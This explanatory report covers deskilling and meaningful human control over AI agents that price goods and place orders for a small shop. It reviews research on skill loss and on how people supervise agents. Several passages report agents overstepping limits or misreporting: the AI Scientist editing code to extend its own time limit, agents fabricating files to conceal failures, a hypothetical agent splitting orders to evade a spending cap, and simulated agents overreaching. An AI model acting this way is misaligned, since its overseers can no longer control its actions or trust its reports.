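# Deskilling and human control when AI agents act on digital platforms and in electronic markets

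## What do deskilling and meaningful human control mean?

Suppose a woman owns a small online shop that sells kettles, torches, heaters and camping stoves. For years she set every price herself and reordered stock on Sunday evenings. Now she gives both jobs to an AI agent. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks, including actions such as purchases or trades, with limited human input. The agent reads her sales figures and her rivals' prices, changes her prices several times a day and places orders with her suppliers. She is its principal, the person or firm on whose behalf an agent acts.

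Her kettle shop is on a digital platform, an online service that connects groups of users, such as buyers and sellers, and sets the rules for their dealings. The shop is also part of an electronic market, where computers handle offers, prices and trades. Stock exchanges are electronic markets too, so the long record of automated trading is relevant to her shop.

Her arrangement raises two worries. After a year or two, she may no longer be able to tell a good price from a bad one. She also may not really control what the agent does in her name, even though she owns the account and can switch the agent off. The first worry comes from the sociology of work and the psychology of industrial control rooms, and the second from an argument about weapons. The two are connected because correcting an agent takes skill.

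### Deskilling, never-skilling and job loss

Deskilling is the loss of a skill because a machine now does the work that kept it in practice. The owner could price a heater in October without much thought, but after the agent has done it for three winters, she may no longer be able to. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because a machine did the work through which the person would have learned it. If the owner hires an assistant after the agent arrives, he has no pricing skill to lose because he has never priced anything.

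Deskilling is separate from job loss, though writers often mention them together. The owner keeps her job while her skill fades, whereas a dismissed pricing clerk still knows how to set prices. *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, a news feature in Communications of the ACM, counts both among the harms of earlier technologies. It also quotes Matt Beane, who studies technology and work at the University of California, Santa Barbara, on how AI can speed up senior engineers while depriving younger ones of the chance to learn beside them. This lack of opportunity to learn, called never-skilling, can occur even when a firm lays nobody off.

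The word "deskilling" has an older sense that applies to jobs more than to people, made famous by Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). Braverman built his case on the writings of Frederick Taylor, the American engineer behind "scientific management". Taylor spent twenty-six years testing the choices a machinist makes when cutting metal, reduced the results to a slide rule, and made his machinists follow it instead of their own judgement. Braverman called the principle the separation of conception from execution. Managers collect what workers know, keep the planning to themselves and hand back simple instructions, because workers who need less training cost less and are easier to control. The main objection is that a craft can decline without the workforce as a whole losing skill, since new industries and machines bring new skilled jobs. John Bellamy Foster, introducing the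 1998 edition of Braverman's book, reports the complaint that it dwelt on deskilling and neglected "reskilling", and Attewell (1987), in *The Deskilling Controversy*, attacked the thesis on theoretical, empirical and methodological grounds. Braverman had anticipated some of this criticism. He granted that the growth of technical and administrative staff complicated the picture, but held that such openings only masked a long decline. Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman's Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025) points out that he thought a straight-line version of the thesis too simple.

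That debate concerns whole economies, and the shop owner's problem does not depend on its outcome. Her case also differs from Braverman's factory, where management takes the thinking away from workers, because she is the management and hands over the thinking herself to free up her Sunday evenings. *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (Qin and Cheon, 2026) summarises another criticism, that Braverman cast workers as passive. Whether or not that criticism is fair, the shop owner is not passive. Braverman's point about who holds the knowledge still applies to her. The agent works out what the prices should be, rather than just entering prices she has chosen, so she loses the practice of working them out.

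### From weapons to shopkeeping

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which, once launched, select and attack targets without further human intervention. The campaign group Article 36 proposed that humans, not computers and their algorithms, should remain in control of decisions about lethal force, and so remain morally responsible for them. Many scholars and policy-makers agreed, but nobody had a detailed theory of what the phrase meant, so neither lawmakers nor engineers could derive a requirement from it.

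*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) develops an account of such control, starting from the claim that having a human "in the loop" is not enough. A person whose whole job is to press a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop and causes the outcome every time, but she has neither the information nor the options to change it for a reason.

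Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven base their account of meaningful human control on the work of John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, two philosophers of free will. Fischer and Ravizza argue that people are responsible for an action when the process that led to it can respond to reasons and is their own. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the result, because they chose to use the coin. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow the process to include machines, and arrive at two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

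Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call the first condition tracking. The system has to respond to the human reasons that matter in the circumstances, however many layers of software lie between the person and the result. It also has to respond to the facts on which those reasons depend. A system meets this condition only if it would have behaved differently had the reasons or the facts been different, so good results so far are not enough to show that it does. They cite an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies very well but was detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and so would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

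The problem in the snow example can also arise in the shop. Suppose that on ordinary days the agent sets prices close to what the owner would have chosen. Then a storm cuts the power across the county, demand for torches and camping stoves triples, and the agent doubles their prices. The owner would have left them unchanged, because her customers are her neighbours and she thinks it wrong to profit from a blackout. The agent had been responding to demand rather than to her reasons all along, so it was failing tracking even before the storm, when its prices were still close to hers.

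The other condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may justly hold them to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commander's business, and commanders who accept responsibility but overrate the weapon. Together they have the required understanding, but no one person has all of it, so the condition is not met. The same can easily happen in the shop. The agent's developers know that it handles sudden spikes in demand badly, but regard prices as the shop owner's responsibility. The owner knows that angry buyers will write to her, but believes the agent is better at setting prices than she is.

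Tracing can base responsibility on earlier conduct. A drunk driver may be unable to steer at the moment of the crash and still be responsible, because he chose to drink knowing that he would drive. Similarly, the owner may be responsible for the torches because of what she did, or failed to check, on the day she switched the agent on.

Under these two conditions, a system is under meaningful human control when it responds to the relevant human reasons and some person understands it well enough to answer for what it does. Such control does not guarantee decent behavior. If the owner wants to overcharge people during a blackout and knowingly sets the agent to do so, the agent is fully under her control and she is to blame.

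The conditions for meaningful human control fit the shop owner's case in a weaker form, and how much weaker is open to argument. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, observes that people now use the term in many settings besides weapons, to avoid "responsibility gaps", cases in which no moral agent is responsible for what a system did. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven had in mind activities that threaten life, bodily integrity, freedom or privacy, and their one worked civilian example is the self-driving car. They write about moral reasons, whereas most of the owner's reasons are commercial. They do allow the standard to vary, and suggest that a service robot in a shop may need to respond less finely to a person's distress than one in healthcare.

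### Approving, monitoring and setting limits

People who agree that a human should be in control often disagree about when the human should act. One answer is that the owner should approve each price or order the agent proposes before it takes effect. The philosopher Peter Asaro took this position on weapons, insisting that a human operator decide on each attack shortly before it begins.

Another form of control is monitoring with the power to stop. The agent acts by itself while its owner watches a dashboard and can question, halt or reverse what it does. This is human oversight in the strict sense. Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, says that before using an autonomous drone, a general must consider, among other things, whether the staff could deactivate it immediately.

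The shop owner can instead set limits in advance: no torch above £15, no more than £500 a week to any supplier, and no new suppliers. The legal scholar Mark Roorda argued that commanders who follow proper targeting procedures, such as NATO's, keep sufficient control even if no human takes part in the attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that a person can have control in the morally relevant sense without being near the event in time or space. But they think whoever sets the limits must understand what they are limiting, and they doubt that existing procedures ensure this, because a commander would have to know so much about the weapon's accuracy, software and resistance to tampering. A shop owner can also set a limit without fully understanding it. If she sets a minimum margin of ten per cent and the agent calculates it before the platform's fees, she can lose money on every kettle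 even though the agent follows her rule.

The three arrangements require her skill at different times. When she approves requests, she uses it all day, which might even preserve it, provided that she is still judging the two-hundredth request and not just clearing it. The decline in attention under repeated requests is called approval fatigue. When she monitors the agent, she needs her skill rarely and without warning, and she has to resist automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. When she sets limits, she uses her skill once, at the start, when her knowledge of the trade is freshest but she knows least about the agent.

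### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of what automation does to the person who remains in charge. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about industrial process plants, with some examples from cockpits. In the five-page paper, she argues from earlier studies and from experience of such plants, without an experiment of her own.

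A designer who regards the human operator as unreliable automates whatever can be automated. The operator keeps the tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, which tend to be checking that the automatic system works and taking over when it doesn't.

Operators need skill to take over from an automated system, and they keep that skill by using it. An experienced operator who moves a process to a new level makes few adjustments and the output settles quickly, whereas a novice overshoots and the output swings around the target. Physical skills decline without practice, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may now be a novice. Knowledge also becomes harder to retrieve when people seldom use it, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what follows. Bainbridge thought people retain little of what they learn in a classroom without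 practice.

Operators also need a sense of what the process is currently doing, which goes out of date faster than their other knowledge. In manual plants, they would come into the control room a quarter or half an hour before their shift to pick it up. Someone who suddenly has to step in must act without it.

The operator takes over when something has gone wrong, so the situation is likely to be unusual and to require more skill than average. Automation leaves the operator with the cases that need the most skill, but removes the routine work that maintained it.

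Having operators monitor an automated system does not solve the problem. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching a source on which very little happened for more than about half an hour. Alarms help, but someone still has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a plant uses a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator is in no position to check those decisions one by one, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. A pricing agent could do the same by cutting the price slightly each week to keep sales steady while a product goes out of fashion. The owner would see steady sales until there was no margin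 left.

Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators could not be expected to have those skills. Decades later, this problem came to be called never-skilling. She called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the most spending on training.

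Bainbridge's point about manual dexterity doesn't apply to a shop, since setting prices requires no fine timing of the hand, but her point about knowledge seems to. Her point about time pressure may not always apply. She concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't hurried, and she recommended automatic shutdown for processes that are cheap and simple to shut down. The owner of a small shop can usually pause her agent and think until morning, but a trading firm often can't. In *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) later looked for the same ironies in three domains that depend heavily on technology.

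### Authority without ability

Suppose that two years in, her main supplier goes bankrupt in November. The agent keeps placing orders that nobody will fill, so she pauses it, as guides to oversight would advise. That stops the orders, but she now has to price and restock several hundred products by hand in the busiest month of the year, with stock levels already wrong. She no longer remembers which lines sell before Christmas or which supplier needs six weeks' notice. She has full authority over the agent but lacks fallback skill, the ability to do a task unaided when the automated system fails or is unavailable.

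People can also have the skill to spot an agent's mistake but lack the access to correct it. A warehouse worker may see at a glance that the agent has ordered ten times too many heaters, but have no login to cancel the order. Knowing who is allowed to intervene is therefore not enough to establish who could do it well.

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, mainly criticize existing frameworks for meaningful human control for this gap. In their view, the frameworks treat people's ability to take over as stable and always available. This is a little harsh on Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who ask for training and for people who are psychologically able to do their part. But their tracing condition does not specify how long the required understanding lasts, and an owner who met the condition on the day she switched the agent on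 may not meet it two years later.

The paper by Margondai and colleagues is theoretical, so it offers predictions rather than measurements. Most of the existing measurements come from other fields, such as colonoscopy. The paper does make the useful point that people relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, so the owner has probably not lost her feel for prices permanently. Margondai and colleagues see the danger in the delay, because she needs that skill in November and might not have it back until February.

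## Does relying on AI weaken people's skills?

To find out whether the shop owner can still price a heater, someone would have to switch the agent off and watch her try. Her sales figures only measure how well she and the agent do together, and the agent may be doing nearly all of the work. An owner who could run her shop without the agent might have the same margins as one who couldn't.

The useful studies are therefore those in which researchers looked at how people performed without AI after working with it for a time. The main ones come from schools, software, hospitals and customer support. None involved an AI agent that buys or sells, so they apply to the shop only by analogy.

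### Maths pupils with two kinds of chatbot

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes the clearest demonstration, a field experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school pupils in Turkey. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school that led the work, the pupils practised maths in three groups. One could use GPT Base, a chat interface similar to ordinary ChatGPT that gave answers on request. Another could use GPT Tutor, which had input from teachers and gave hints but not solutions. A control group used textbooks and other traditional resources. All the pupils then took an exam without AI.

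During practice, pupils with the open chatbot solved 48% more problems correctly than the control group, and pupils with the tutor solved 127% more. But on the exam, the open-chatbot group scored 17% worse than the control group. The tutor group did no better than pupils who had practised on their own, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. Both tools would have looked successful if judged only on practice scores.

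Bastani and colleagues think that pupils used the open chatbot as a crutch, getting through the exercises without doing the work themselves. The groups differed only in the tools they had, so the tools very likely caused the difference in exam scores. It's harder to say which feature of the tutor prevented the damage, because it combined hints with teachers' input and the experiment didn't test them separately. The practice scores also overstate the tutor's benefit, since there was no sign that its users learned more than pupils with a textbook.

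These pupils were learning something new, so their lower scores are a case of never-skilling. The experiment provides little evidence of how they would do after years of AI use. Tsipursky (2026) warns in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* against applying the 17% figure to education in general.

Other experiments with AI help have had better results. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024), 274 people worked on four areas of maths. Those who got help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who got none. The help consisted of worked solutions, so seeing an answer doesn't always prevent learning. But this was an easier test than the Turkish experiment, where the control group at least had its textbooks.

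Research from 2026 is also mixed. FutureEd describes *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a June working paper that has not yet been peer reviewed, as further evidence that pupils use AI to skip the thinking they would have learned from. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* (2026) covers AI mentoring for disadvantaged pupils in which the AI was not allowed to give answers, and reports that it helped them regulate their own learning. Regulating one's own learning is a different outcome from doing maths unaided, but the finding fits the Turkish result.

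### Programmers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 people who programmed regularly in Python, more than half of whom had coded for at least seven years. None had used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio as fast as they could, with access to instructions and web search. A random half also had an AI chat assistant that could write the full, correct code for both tasks.

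Afterwards everyone took a 14-question quiz without AI on reading code, finding errors in it and the concepts behind the tasks. Lenharo (2026) reports in *Is AI ruining our skills?* that the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was widest on finding errors, the skill programmers most need for checking AI-written code.

The AI group wasn't significantly faster on average, but everyone in it finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time. An employer who looked only at finished work would therefore have ranked the AI group higher, even though it scored lower on the quiz.

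Shen and Tamkin think errors explain much of the difference. The typical participant without AI ran into three errors while coding, compared with one for the typical AI user. Some errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, and people had to correct that misunderstanding to get past them. The AI users ran into far fewer of these.

The assistant didn't affect everyone equally. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users into six patterns.

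| How participants used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
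| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 33%. The twelve in the bottom three averaged about 69%, roughly the same as people who had no AI. On these numbers, only those who let the assistant do the thinking did worse than people without AI. Time spent doesn't explain the difference, because the people who kept asking the assistant to fix their code took longest and learned least. Typing the AI's code out by hand instead of pasting it didn't help either.

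The 86% in this table comes from two people. Participants also chose their own way of working, so those who asked good questions may have been better programmers who would have scored well anyway. Only the overall comparison between the AI group and the control group was randomised.

The trial was also short, and the quiz came straight after the tasks. Participants received a flat fee and might never use the library again, so they had less reason to learn it than an employee would. Shen and Tamkin argue that AI agents would do more harm than the chat assistant they tested, because even writing a question takes some thought and users need to ask an agent fewer questions. This is plausible, but they didn't test an agent.

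### Experienced doctors

The best-known evidence on deskilling, as opposed to never-skilling, comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist uses a camera to look for growths in the large bowel. Some of these growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. AI software can analyze the video and mark suspicious spots on the screen. Hospitals judge endoscopists partly by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

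Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy at the end of 2021 and used it on some days but not others. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the software was introduced, they found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the 648 examinations done without it, a drop of six percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

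Budzyń and colleagues compared the same centres before and after AI was introduced, without randomly assigning doctors to use it or not, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed to the decline. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 in a period of about the same length afterwards. The doctors may have been busier, and they were seeing somewhat different patients.

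Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex, and the decline remained. But they did not know the reason for the examination for more than a third of the patients, and they had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start fell the most. This could be deskilling, but unusually high rates also tend to fall back towards the average on their own. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, adds seasonal variation to the possible explanations. Its search found no other direct evidence of clinical deskilling.

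When the AI was on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which is also below the 28.4% from before the software arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because the unaided doctors in those trials had already got worse through exposure to it. That could be right, but a change in the patients or the workload could also explain why the rate was lower both with and without the AI. The difference between 25.3% and 28.4% is small enough to be chance, so it doesn't settle the question.

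Even if the AI did cause the decline, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to such support become less motivated and less focused when it is off. A missed adenoma is equally bad for the patient either way, but the cause affects how easily doctors can recover, because attention can return quickly while a lost ability has to be relearned. These doctors had been in the profession for 27.6 years on average, so it would be surprising if they had forgotten within three months what an adenoma looks like.

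Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, studied how endoscopists perform after they stop using AI. Mori also worked on the Polish study. Thirteen endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies between 2021 and 2025, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more.

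Six of the thirteen doctors were experienced, and their rate changed little: it was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after it was removed. The seven inexperienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% after it was removed. Once Pedersen and colleagues had adjusted for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors' rate after AI was no better or worse than before it, so their improvement did not last.

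Pedersen and colleagues attribute the contrast with Poland to timing. The Polish doctors' unaided work got worse while they were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. The decline may be temporary.

The Norwegian trial can't rule out deskilling. For the experienced doctors, its margin of error allows a fall of about five points, nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the seven trainees did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The trainees' first and last phases were also 17 months apart on average, so they might have improved anyway. Without a comparison group of trainees who never had AI, such improvement could hide a loss.

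The same doubt applies to a Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues, which followed endoscopists for three years. Across more than 4,700 examinations, unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved, while weaker ones stayed at the same level. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial on the study, calls the results reassuring. But the study took place at a single centre and included no beginners, and some of the software's developers were on the research team.

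Together, these studies suggest that experienced doctors who alternate between working with and without AI may pay less attention on the days without it. They don't establish that a doctor who stops using AI is permanently worse.

### Accountants and pilots

A few months is a short time in which to lose a professional skill, but older forms of automation, which people have used for decades, can provide longer-term evidence. Lenharo describes a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila, an information-systems researcher, and his team of a group of accountants who had relied on non-AI accounting software for more than ten years. When the software was taken away, the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine parts of their job.

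This is probably the closest case to the shop owner's, because it involves commercial work in which software did whole tasks for years. But the study looked at only one group of accountants and had no comparison group who had kept working by hand. It shows that such forgetting can happen, but not how common it is.

Airline pilots have long worked with automation. Stephen Casner and colleagues, in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), had 16 of them fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the controls well, even when they said they rarely practised. They had much more trouble with the mental tasks of manual flight, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigational step or noticing that an instrument had failed.

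Bainbridge worried that operators would lose manual skills as well as knowledge. Among Casner's pilots, manual skills held up better than thinking skills, which is bad news for the shop owner, whose work is almost all thinking. More encouragingly, pilots who let their minds wander less while the automation was flying tended to do better on the thinking tasks, which suggests that following the flight in their heads went along with keeping more of the skill. But with only 16 pilots and no test from earlier in their careers, the study can't show how much skill any of them had lost, and some may never have been good at navigating without a map.

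### Customer-support workers who seem to have learned

The best evidence on the other side comes from Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond's *Generative AI at Work* (2025), a study of 5,172 customer-support workers. The workers' firm introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies during customer chats. According to Tsipursky, workers with access to the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, and newer and less skilled workers gained the most.

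That figure measures work with AI, so by itself it doesn't show whether workers' skills changed. Brynjolfsson and co-authors tested this using outages, when workers had to carry on without the assistant's suggestions. Workers who had been using the assistant kept some of their gains during these outages. If the AI had merely been doing the work for them, their performance should have fallen back to where it started. Less experienced workers had also begun to communicate more like the stronger performers, which suggests that they had picked up good habits from the suggested replies.

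These beginners used AI heavily in a real job and apparently became more capable, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI assistance always erodes skill. This evidence also has a practical advantage over the programming trial, because the beginners were doing paid work and would face the same kind of problem again the next day.

Nobody designed the outages to test workers, so they provide weaker evidence than a randomised test would. A worker who copes during an outage might do worse after a month without the assistant. The study also covers only one firm and one kind of work. The most skilled workers may have gained nothing in quality from the assistant. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026) note in *Managing the Human Fallback* that the quality of these workers' work declined slightly, but this decline was in their performance with the assistant, so it isn't evidence that they lost skill.

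Shen and Tamkin mention two experiments in other office work in which AI improved people's performance only while they were using it. In one, consultants with no technical background did data-science tasks better, and in the other, people wrote better emails and performance reviews. The participants hadn't learned from using AI, though there was no sign that it had harmed them.

Tsipursky suggests that the support workers learned because they got feedback and could soon use it. A worker who edits a suggested reply and sends it sees how the customer reacts, and can apply the lesson with another customer a few minutes later, whereas a pupil who copies out a solution finishes the exercise without such feedback. Tsipursky presents this as a hypothesis, since the studies didn't compare the two situations.

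People who learn from AI can also learn its mistakes. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "mis-skilling" for acquiring a flawed skill that looks like real learning. It cites an experiment in which medical students who saw misleading AI explanations made worse diagnoses than students who saw no explanation, and their confidence no longer matched their accuracy. A support worker could pick up bad habits from an AI assistant as easily as good ones, and an outage of the assistant would not necessarily expose them.

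### What separates learning from loss

The evidence for skill loss is strongest when the AI supplies the answer and the person doesn't have to work anything out. The Turkish experiment provides the best evidence because it randomly assigned pupils to an AI that gave answers or one that gave hints, and only the one that gave answers did damage. The programmers' six patterns fit this, and so do the pilots who let their minds wander. The worked solutions in the ChatGPT maths study are a partial exception. Skill loss seems to depend on whether people still have to think about the problem, which they can easily avoid when the AI gives answers on request.

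Lack of unaided practice probably matters too, but the evidence is mixed. The accountants went more than ten years without practice and forgot their routines. The Polish doctors, however, did nearly half their examinations without AI after it arrived, and their unaided work still got worse. The Norwegians used AI throughout their middle phase and showed no clear loss afterwards. If practice alone protected skill, the Polish and Norwegian results should have been reversed. Perhaps the Polish decline came from the change in patients, or perhaps unaided work preserves skill only when people give it their full attention.

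Beginners risk never-skilling, but they also have the most to gain from good examples, as the newer support workers did. An experienced professional can also be a novice at a particular task. In the programming trial, people without AI outscored people with it at every level of coding experience, because Trio was new to all of them. If the shop owner starts selling solar panels and leaves the pricing to her agent from the first day, her years of selling kettles may not help her much.

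The AI in these studies is old by now. The pupils and programmers used versions of GPT-4, and the Polish doctors used software from 2021. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* (2026), a meta-analysis, found no significant difference in learning effects between model versions, or between short and long interventions. That is some reason to think the older results still apply to chatbots, but less reason to think they apply to agents, which leave a person much less to do.

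People can't reliably judge their own skills, either. Tsim and colleagues cite a study of 157 first-year medical students, working with simulated patients, in which at least 95% overestimated their own performance. The programmers who used AI did have some idea of what they had missed, since they rated their learning lower than the others rated theirs, and some told Shen and Tamkin that they had been "lazy". Lenharo reports a recent US survey in which 77% of physicians were worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. Their worry may well be justified, but it isn't a measure of actual skill loss.

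The shop owner's arrangement has most of the features associated with losing a skill. The agent sets the prices before she has thought about them, and she hasn't priced anything herself for two years. Unlike the support workers, she gets little useful feedback, because the agent changes a price, tracks how buyers respond and changes it again before she looks at the figures. Her years of earlier experience offer some protection, and she might keep more of her skill if she regularly guessed the right price before checking the agent's choice. On this evidence, she is more likely to lose the skill than to sharpen it, though nobody can say how fast.

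## Can people effectively supervise AI agents?

Even an owner who had kept all her skill might not notice that her agent had mispriced a heater. She would have to be looking at the right moment and know what the agent had done and why.

Most of the evidence on whether people can effectively supervise AI agents comes from programmers, who adopted agents before other professions did. One experiment used a simulated agent to test people from outside the software industry on everyday tasks. None of the studies below followed anyone whose agent was running a real shop.

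### How an agent differs from a chatbot

A shop owner who asks a chatbot what to charge for a kettle gets one answer, which she can compare with what she knows. If she tells an agent to keep her kettle prices competitive, she has much more to check, including which rivals it looked at, whether it counted their delivery charges and which of her products it treated as kettles.

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh use fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory to explain the difference. They say a user delegates discretion as well as action to an agent by letting it choose the procedure. The agent can misread the user's goal when it makes a plan, and can depart from the plan when it meets an obstacle, which Passi and Singh call the goal-plan-execution gap.

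The AI Scientist, a system that Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to automate research, let users limit how long an experiment ran. When experiments went over the limit during testing, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Anyone who read only the results would have missed this. Similarly, a purchasing agent could get round a business owner's £500 weekly limit by splitting a large order between two accounts with the same supplier, and she would see only that the stock had arrived.

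A supervisor cannot realistically read everything an agent did. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, list what a conscientious supervisor would have to follow: the agent's written reasoning, the tools it picks, the instructions it passes to them, its changes of plan and its exchanges with other software. An agent produces all this faster than a person can read it. Relying on the agent's own summary is easier, but the summary may be wrong. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures by substituting other sources for ones they couldn't reach, or by fabricating files. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) points out that studies of how people read these summaries do not establish what the summaries contain.

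The person supervising an AI agent is usually also the customer, so she has a reason to hurry that an outside auditor doesn't. For example, a shop owner may want her heaters restocked by Monday, and each check she makes of the agent's work delays the restocking.

Passi and Singh conclude that a supervisor needs to know what the system can and can't do, see what it is doing, have real control over it and be able to step in before the damage is done. Companies tend to provide only the means of stepping in, such as a pause button or an approval prompt, but a supervisor can't use a pause button well without knowing when to press it. Passi and Singh warn that users then become "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for failures they were in no position to prevent. The laboratory team in their fieldwork mostly checked agents' work afterwards, so the fieldwork is better evidence about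 auditing than about live supervision.

### Automation bias, approval fatigue and losing track

Automation bias is hard to isolate in work with agents. The closest result comes from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), in which 12 people looked for errors in agents' work. They found errors faster with an interface designed for this, but when they missed one, they were more confident that the agent had got it right. The difference in confidence was large by the usual standards of psychology, though its size is very uncertain with only 12 people. Overconfidence also isn't quite the same as ignoring contrary evidence.

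*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a larger experiment on what people let an agent do. In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, calendar tasks and an airport trip. The agent proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the tasks. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for, and included reading bank transactions, buying a $25 lounge pass and posting publicly that the user was travelling.

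One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, an AI model approved some actions and referred the rest, including all seven cases of overreach, to the user. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| How people controlled the agent | People | Average requests seen | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved when asked |
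|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 34 | 18 | 60% | 40% |
| AI model referred some actions | 44 | 10 | 54% | 46% |
| Set rules in advance | 35 | 10.9 | 40% | 67% |

People who had to approve every action still let through two in five of the actions they hadn't requested. Some of these approvals weren't really mistakes. Thirty of the 34 people in that group let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. It's harder to explain why 12 of them let it read private messages.

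Setting rules in advance blocked the least overreach of the three methods. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved most of the overreach when the agent asked. Setting rules may have made them feel they had already dealt with the dangerous cases, though Yan didn't test this. The groups also weren't perfectly comparable, because Yan recruited some of the rule-setters later to even up the numbers. People in all three groups reported a high degree of control, which suggests that feeling in control is a poor guide to how much overreach gets through.

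Yan's results don't fit easily with a simple account of approval fatigue, in which more requests make people less careful, because the people who saw the most requests, 18, were the most careful. But the whole session took about 11 minutes, which is hardly long enough to tire anyone. By contrast, Anthropic reports that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

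The only evidence over longer periods is observational. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects, covering 11,429 reviews over about seven months. Reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Meanwhile, their comments on particular lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

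The agents received updates during those months, so their code may have improved, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of its quality. They argue that the drop in comments points to fading attention, because reviewers who had merely come to trust the agents would still inspect the code as closely as before. But close readers also write fewer comments when they find fewer faults. Stronger evidence is that approval rose more with the number of reviews someone had done than with the date, whereas improvements to the agents would have come with the date. Even this isn't decisive, since reviewers gain experience as time passes. Approval of code written by humans fell in the same projects, so reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general, but this is equally consistent with better agents and fading attention.

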